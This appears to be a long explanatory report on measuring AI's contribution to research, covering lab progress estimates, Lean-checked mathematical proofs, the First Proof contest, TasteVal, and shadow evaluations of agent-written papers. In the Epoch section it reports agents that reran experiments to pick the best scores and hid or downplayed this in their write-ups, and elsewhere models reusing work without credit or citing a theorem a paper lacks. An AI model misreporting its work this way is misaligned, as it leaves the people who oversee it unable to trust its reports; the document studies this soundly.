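These estimates affect what Anthropic has to do under its own safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects such progress. Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. In an amended filing to investors on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for faster progress because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,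 not what it had observed from current models.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

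A strong bottleneck would produce this pattern of a large rise in AI-written code and little change in the final result. But the two laboratories' figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different indices, and DeepMind was reporting on itself while METR was assessing another organisation. AI may also be more useful at one company than at the other because their models, their computing or their researchers' ways of working differ.

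In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This makes DeepMind's position harder to interpret. The company may have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something the index didn't capture, such as more frequent releases.

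Both statements could also be true of the same period. If new discoveries are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, a laboratory needs more research effort each year just to maintain its pace. AI could be supplying much of that effort at DeepMind while the index keeps rising at a steady rate. To measure AI's contribution, the company would need to estimate how much slower progress would have been without it.

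## Judging results in mathematics, where proofs can be checked

Outsiders have to take much of the evidence about progress inside AI laboratories on trust, but anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof, regardless of who found it or what they hoped to gain. In some cases, a computer program can check it. Mathematics therefore provides the strongest evidence that models can produce new research.

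### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers therefore need to trust that program, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

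Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the announced result. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless author might instead write that for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if both are prime, *p* + *q* = *n*. This version is trivially true, because if *p* is 4, the condition "if both are prime" fails and the sum can be anything. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would show nothing about sums of primes.

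An author can also assume the difficult part of a proof, because Lean lets users add their own axioms. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, although Lean then gives a warning. In April 2025, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025) announced a proof of the hypothesis that compiled without a "sorry", but mathematicians went on treating the problem as open. A tool called comparator makes the check stricter. Given a trusted version of the statement, it tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms.

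Programs that check an answer can be less dependable than programs that check a proof. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection of open problems because their checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

A checked proof also may not be new. Anthropic used AI to translate the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and described the verification as the new part. This is useful because experts can take years to evaluate a long proof, but translating a known proof is a different skill from finding one.

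### Questions to ask about an announced result

1. Was the problem open, and had people tried hard to solve it? Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a problem that its author withdrew from a test of AI after a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.
2. How many problems did the model try? In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced ten results that had each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.
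3. Who chose the approach? For one problem in February, OpenAI's prompt included the advice "Try using a BSS barrier type argument", as Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) pointed out. Naming the right technique can remove much of the difficulty.
4. What earlier work did the proof use, and did it give credit? "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, so the answer is usually a matter of degree.
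5. Who understands the proof? Lean can confirm a proof that no person has followed from beginning to end.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. It was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in a notice called *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

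The formal statement is easier to trust here than in most cases because checkers had a version that predated the proof. That version was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it. The problem was certainly open, and generations of mathematicians had tried to solve it.

The number of attempts matters less for a problem this famous, because nobody could have picked it afterwards to suit the result. Even so, Anthropic reported in August that an earlier request to work on the hypothesis had led Claude to a new partial result about the zeta function, but no proof. We can't estimate how often Claude would solve problems this hard from one success after at least one failure.

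Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the approach. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore did not produce the proof autonomously. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes crediting people only with what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as a decisive observation. Applying this rule would mean giving Claude the problem again without Alpöge's guidance. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who should receive the $1 million it offers for a proof, because its rules predate AI.

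Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read 17 million lines. Five days after the release, a version with 76,000 lines appeared, which would take the same reader about 21 hours to read. Even then, the reader would only have seen the steps and might not know why the argument works.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

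On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The results include a way to multiply large integers faster than most experts had thought possible. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which suggests that the model usually chose the approach. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so readers can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

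This time OpenAI did give the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems. Combining that number with Leech and colleagues' percentages gives three success rates.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
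| A complete solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 3.9% |

A rate of 6% is more impressive here than it would be in an exam, because these were open problems, and solving even one can make a mathematician's reputation. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most didn't come from lucky searches for one. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and a different selection could have given a very different rate, so 6% isn't the chance that the model would solve a problem that a particular mathematician brought to it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes the fairer method of testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

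The low rate also makes checking more important. Suppose a model correctly solves a fraction *s* of the problems it tries, and gives a convincing but wrong proof for a fraction *f* of the rest. The share of its proofs that are right is

*s* / (*s* + *f*(1 − *s*))

If a model correctly proves 6% of the problems it is given and offers wrong proofs for 5% of the rest, only 56% of its proofs are right, even though it rarely gives a wrong one. If Lean rejects the wrong proofs, every remaining proof is right. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies whenever someone gives a model very difficult problems and has no checker.

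OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. By October 10 another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but that is a minimum, because readers had had only four days to check them. OpenAI had warned in its notes that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

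The cost was low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. Each complete solution took about 17 attempts, so if the failures cost the same, each solution cost $1,700 to $17,000, excluding the time specialists will spend reading the manuscripts. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and will fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

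### First Proof

Companies choose which breakthroughs to announce. In First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, researchers supply problems from their own work that they have solved but not published, so the solutions can't be in a model's training data.

In the informal first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI claimed six correct answers, including one to the problem for which its prompt had suggested a technique.

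For the second round, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the systems themselves. Each had 24 hours and one attempt at each of ten problems, with no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three reading each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without another review. Correct solutions passed regardless of the quality of their writing and citations.

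The third round, in October, allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with 8 in June. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its average score was at least 0.5. A wrong answer could score below zero while a blank scored zero, which gave systems an incentive to leave a problem blank if they couldn't solve it. Referees graded exposition and attribution separately.

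| Round | System | Main model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 10 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The model alone | 5 of 10 |
| June | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | 7 of 10 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 10 |
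| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

Technical faults affected two of the June scores. Timeouts disrupted Momus, and ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors.

The rounds had different problems and scoring, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling them. Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A score of seven out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%. The increase from five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to seven for GPT-6 Astra could therefore be due to chance or easier problems, though it is consistent with the other evidence of rapid progress.

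The October scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. Of two systems built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and the other solved four, while the model alone solved seven. According to First Proof (2026), the model alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil $1,888, so the two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. Siege left five problems blank, which saved the referees some work, but only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, so its answers were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's.

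The referees' reports show why a correct proof isn't always fit to publish. Problem 2 in June, contributed by Richard Schwartz, closely resembled a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Some solutions kept the same labels for points without crediting the source, and the organisers wrote that they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain. That theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove, and it deduced its answer from it. By October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

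In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) compared the June scores with the abilities of top mathematicians, but the test wasn't designed to support that comparison. People had solved all ten problems because the organisers accepted only solved problems, just as every engineer in the Buildrix study passed by design. The organisers had also tried each problem on several leading models beforehand, and none solved any of the final ten. Nobody asked one mathematician to attempt all ten problems, in ten different fields, in a day.

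### Solving a problem and understanding it

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected on September 11, 2026 to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that this use harms mathematics and that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

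The proxy worked well when people found the proofs, because someone who solved a difficult problem had usually learned why the answer was true and could teach others. A model can produce a proof without explaining why the answer is true. In June, one First Proof referee described a correct solution to Problem 6 as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee the answer only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge and Claude's proof covers the form that the test needs, so the guarantee now holds whether or not anyone can explain why. A proof can also give people new ideas to study. On Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil impressed the referees by using a different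 method from the human solution and proving a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

This reply shows that AI proofs can help mathematics, but it doesn't fully answer the medallists, because someone still has to turn a proof into an explanation. If prizes and jobs go to whoever announces a proof first, mathematicians will have less reason to write those explanations. Neither side disputes that models can find difficult proofs, which is the ability that matters for a claim that they match skilled mathematicians.

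### How the problems compare with doctoral work

Before the June test, contributors recorded how hard they thought their problems were. Several described how long they had spent or what kind of student could solve the problem.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | None |
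| 10, operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year doctoral student | None |
| 5, random equations | Four to five weeks for a group of three | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |

These times did not reliably predict which problems the systems could solve. The systems failed on a problem suited to a good doctoral student, but two of them solved one that had taken two mathematicians months. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing publications. A research group that wants to use a model should therefore consider how close a problem is to known work, as well as how long it would take a person.

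The October result is specific enough to state as a parity claim. Given a precisely stated problem whose known proof fits on 12 pages, a system that costs about $190 per problem can usually find, within a day, a proof that specialists accept. Finding such a proof is doctoral-level work, and few if any mathematicians could do it across so many fields. But the claim lacks a human baseline measured under the same conditions. Each system also had only one attempt, so we don't know whether it would solve the same problems again.

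Much of a doctorate happens before there is a precise problem to solve. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed Problem 7, said its novelty was in defining a new geometric object. Sarkar and two colleagues then spent two or three hours trying to prove that the object had a certain property, before finding a counterexample almost at once. All four systems also found counterexamples, but they started from the mathematicians' definition. Abouzaid and colleagues consider inventing good definitions and conjectures at least as important as proving things about them, and they don't yet have a way to test whether AI can invent them.

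## Judging machine learning research, from scored experiments to whole papers

Machine learning has no equivalent of Lean. A researcher who tries a new way of training a model can compare scores before and after, but no program can confirm that the gain is more than luck, that the idea is new or that the result answers the question. Tests of AI agents as researchers differ in how much of this judgment they leave to the agent. In some, the goal and scoring are fixed, and the agent only has to choose its experiments well. In others, it has to find a new method that raises a known score. In the most open tests, the agent is given a question and must decide what evidence would answer it. So far, agents have done worse on tests that leave more to them.

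### Choosing the next experiment

A training run can occupy expensive processors for hours or weeks, so a researcher who chooses better experiments makes more progress on the same budget. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, released in October 2026, to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from programming.

Each of its eight tasks gives the researcher, who may be a person or a model, some data and a goal. The tasks include selecting text to train a language model on, predicting people's preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researcher describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent writes the program, runs it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the score. The researcher then decides what to try next, and continues until they have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The final grade comes from test data that the researcher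 never sees. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so programming skill gives neither people nor models an advantage.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do. An average of three experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts is the standard for it.

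The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares the GPU time that the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

The model and the expert rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower final score, counting the lower scorer's time as the full 40 hours. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never reaches that score, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model attempts each task six times, and its overall figure is a geometric mean. A model that was eight times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would therefore score 2, rather than the arithmetic mean of 4.25.

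Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 20 models with a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, including the coding agent and the GPU, while an expert's cost $9,123. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and results varied enormously between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its multiplier.

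Efficiency has improved much faster than the quality of the final results. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, measured against the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. One reason may be that progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to gain the last 10%. A model that finishes at 90% of the expert's score gets a multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert gets 1, so an 11% better result quadruples the multiplier. The multiplier is useful for estimating how much computing a model could save, but it exaggerates how much better the results are.

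The models also had weaknesses that the multiplier doesn't measure. The strongest experts began by repeating the same run to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also tended to make several changes in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

The models also didn't need original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5 to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Some tuned an existing recipe, some combined published components, and a few changed a component's structure. None contained a component missing from the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20% were tuning, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. TasteVal therefore shows that the best model can beat strong researchers at getting more out of known ideas,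 which is a large part of everyday research. It can't show whether models or researchers would be better at finding new ideas.

The tasks are also unusually tidy, because the researcher can get a reliable score for each submission, typically in under ten minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for practice scores, and the multiplier for Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts didn't attempt this version, so they might have slowed down just as much. Still, hiding the score makes the tasks more like ordinary research, where people often have to devise their own measure of progress.

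### Record times and new ideas

Public contests also show how agents' improvements compare with people's. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. In February, *Aster* (2026) reported that an AI system had cut 1.6 seconds from the record, which had already fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds. Two earlier AI systems had improved the record by 0.9% and 1.3%. Aster's gain came from refining the low-level code that runs on the GPU and avoiding repeated calculations.

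Some of the human contributions were more fundamental. *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model during training. Muon cut the time for a run by 21% in October 2024, and developers later used it to train a far larger model, Kimi K2. Comparing percentages alone is unfair to the agents, because a run still took 31 minutes when Muon arrived, so there was much more time left to save. But agents also recovered only 9.3% of human progress on NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark based on the contest.

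Careful execution can help a lot even without a new idea. The same essay describes an AI method that made a program used in predicting protein structures more than 15% faster than the best versions written by humans. The engineers who had set the problem called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

Agents can use the same kind of search to improve other agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite the scaffold of a research agent, test each new version on a set of scored tasks and keep it only if it did better on hidden data. In eight days the agent proposed 99 versions and kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a scaffold that engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' scaffold on four benchmarks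 not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting, so its gains weren't limited to the tasks used to select it. Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, which developed both scaffolds. All of the tasks had a score to improve.

### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether a model could find a new technique as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during post-training. Each agent got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

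GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. However, it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied techniques it already had access to. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) put Claude Fable 5's share at 2%, which is no useful improvement.

Both agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. When their ideas failed, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). The best of ten identical runs will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even if the new method does nothing. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described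 their supposed innovations in detail without making clear that they were old, useless or both. A research manager would have had to repeat the experiments to find this out.

Exposure to the SDPO paper helped models less than one might expect. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several poor results. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, the model couldn't match the original result. Turning a good idea into a method that works well is therefore difficult in itself.

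The comparison with SDPO is harsh, though. Epoch chose a paper whose method had worked, and many researchers with the same budget would have found nothing as good. A fairer baseline would give several researchers 3,000 GPU hours each and report how many matched SDPO's result. Without that baseline, the 15% result only compares Sol with a known success and doesn't show that Sol did worse than a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups are a problem whatever the baseline.

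### Whole projects, graded by the people who did them

In a shadow evaluation, researchers give an agent the question of an unpublished paper and have that paper's authors grade the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two such evaluations, run in summer 2026 on papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The research question in one was how language models' personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other, which Kirgis and colleagues call TabPFN, required a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

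Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, a separate GPU budget and full web access. It could start other agents to help, including one that read only the finished paper and reviewed it as a referee would. The papers' authors wrote the questions without suggesting a method.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

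The finished papers were poor, and both authors rejected them with confidence.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and identified five causes:

1. The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable result needs. They tried their ideas on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called one such conclusion "a huge leap".
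2. They rarely answered criticism with a new idea. When reviews attacked the design of an experiment, the agents added qualifications or claimed less, so their hypotheses became narrower and duller.
3. They didn't start again when an approach had failed. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it set about arguing that no such method could work.
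4. They managed time and money badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, although they could check the balance at any moment, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.
5. They lost track of their instructions. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

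The agents' own reviewer noticed many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Two bad papers can't establish that models are better at judging research than at doing it, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviews also listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another test of AI-written papers, concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

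Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the model or the scaffold had caused the earlier problems. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. By the time it began to scale up a promising method, it had little money left for writing the paper.

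None of these agents made its paper more attractive by hiding a failure. The Opus agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and Sol reported a negative result. But Sol had concealed its reruns in Epoch's test, so a model that is candid on one project can mislead on another. This may be because Epoch's agents had a number to beat, whereas an agent writing a paper could report that its idea had failed. Two projects are too few to test this explanation, but a manager who sets a numerical target should check especially carefully how an agent reached it.

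### How much the two rejections prove

The graders knew an agent had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they might have been hard on a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. But bias is unlikely to explain most of the result, since the agents' own reviewer found many of the same faults and anyone can check the page counts. The logs, the expert reviews and the public project's paper are available for others to judge.

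The small number of projects is a more serious limitation. Two papers and a handful of runs are good evidence that these agents can fail badly, and in similar ways, but they are too few to estimate a success rate. Kirgis and colleagues also required each agent to write a paper and gave it no option to report that it had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper on TabPFN.

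The study also lacked a human baseline under the same conditions. The original authors took far longer than six days and used much more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked only one question from each paper, set the budget with the authors' advice, and found that the agents left much of it unused. That makes it doubtful that more time would have fixed these papers, but it doesn't show what a good doctoral student would have produced in six days. The student might also have written a weak paper, but probably wouldn't have stopped looking for a method after 14 hours.

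Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 on these projects because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to run more projects with Fable 5 and Opus 5.

### Why one accepted paper is weak evidence

Two AI systems had already passed peer review by 2025, which seems to conflict with those rejections. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference and usually have a lower standard. One of the papers scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Zochi, from the company Intology, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped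 reply to the referees.

Blind review avoids the bias of graders who know that an agent wrote the paper, but it is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on half of those, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements.

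Noise in peer review favors anyone who can submit many papers. Suppose a company submits 20 weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. Agents make papers cheap to produce, and a company can announce an acceptance without mentioning the rejections. As with the mathematical results, readers need to know the number of attempts. Sakana's one acceptance in three submissions is more informative than an acceptance with no total, but the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from about 6% to 79%.

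Referees also check less than many people assume. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line, and some know little about the subject. Referees might not notice that a gain came from 20 selected reruns. An acceptance shows that a paper looked good enough to a few busy readers. Producing such a paper is an achievement for an AI system, but language models should be especially good at it because they are trained on so much well-written text.

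### How a model can match experts and still write a bad paper

Part of the gap between TasteVal and the rejected papers comes from the models, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, which wrote those papers. But Opus 4.8 was also tested on TasteVal and got a multiplier of 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.78. It was therefore close to the best expert when the task had a score, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks.

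In TasteVal, a researcher who runs a bad experiment sees a low score and knows to try something else. The TabPFN agent instead had to decide for itself whether a failed test ruled out an idea or was just too small to show anything, and it decided wrongly several times. TasteVal also keeps the researcher working until the budget runs out, so a model can't lose points by stopping early. A good combination of published techniques earns full marks in TasteVal, but a referee also asks why the result matters and what is new.

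These differences suggest that an agent is more suitable for research in which the group already trusts its measure of success. It may then find improvements faster and more cheaply than a good researcher would. When the hard part is deciding what to measure or when to give up, the same agent may spend a week on work that is well documented but yields nothing useful.

It is unclear how much open-ended work limits AI companies. Kirgis and colleagues accept that models might improve rapidly through many scored improvements, without any agent completing an open-ended project. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, which applies to well-specified tasks, is compatible with that. But someone has to invent a new method, as happened with the Muon optimizer, before agents can refine it. If only people can invent such methods, the rate at which they do so will eventually limit progress.

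Tests of newer models show a similar pattern. METR's November update included models much newer than Opus 4.8, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the shadow evaluations, said the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes another benchmark from the same month, with 25 machine learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and GPUs, and had to design their own experiments and ways of measuring success. All five models fell below the target. Neither result measures how often a current model would produce a publishable paper. Because efficiency on TasteVal is doubling every three months, results from the summer may already understate what the best models can do.

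### Running a shadow evaluation

A research group can run its own shadow evaluation whenever it has a project that isn't yet public. A few changes to the original design would make the result easier to interpret.

1. Write down the question and the budget without hinting at the method. Include at least one question that the group tried and failed to answer, because a set of successful projects makes people look better than they are.
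2. Give the same question, time and computing to a researcher who doesn't know the project. Even one or two people would show whether the deadline was reasonable.
3. Let the agent and the researcher report that they found no good answer. Ask what they would try next.
4. Rerun the main experiment several times before anyone grades the paper, and compare the gain with the variation between runs. Search the logs for results that the paper leaves out.
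5. Remove the names and ask a specialist from outside the project to grade the papers, as well as the original authors. If only the authors dislike the agent's paper, they may simply prefer their own approach.
6. Record every attempt, including those that the group stopped early, and the hours that people spent helping.

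## Deciding what to hand over and how much to check

The agents in the shadow evaluations worked almost alone for six days, but people chose and wrote down the questions beforehand and judged the papers afterwards. Whether handing over a job saves time often depends on how long people spend preparing it and checking the result.

### The parts of supervision

Supervising an agent consists of choosing the problem, writing the request, answering the agent's questions, correcting its course, checking the result and taking responsibility for it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers do most of these tasks while working on their own projects with their usual agents. The developers put much of their effort into the plan, which also served as the agent's instructions. While the agent worked, some monitored it and others planned another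 job or watched YouTube. When they found a fault, they explained it to the agent, or fixed it themselves if that was quicker.

Most corrections seem to be about what the person wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands.

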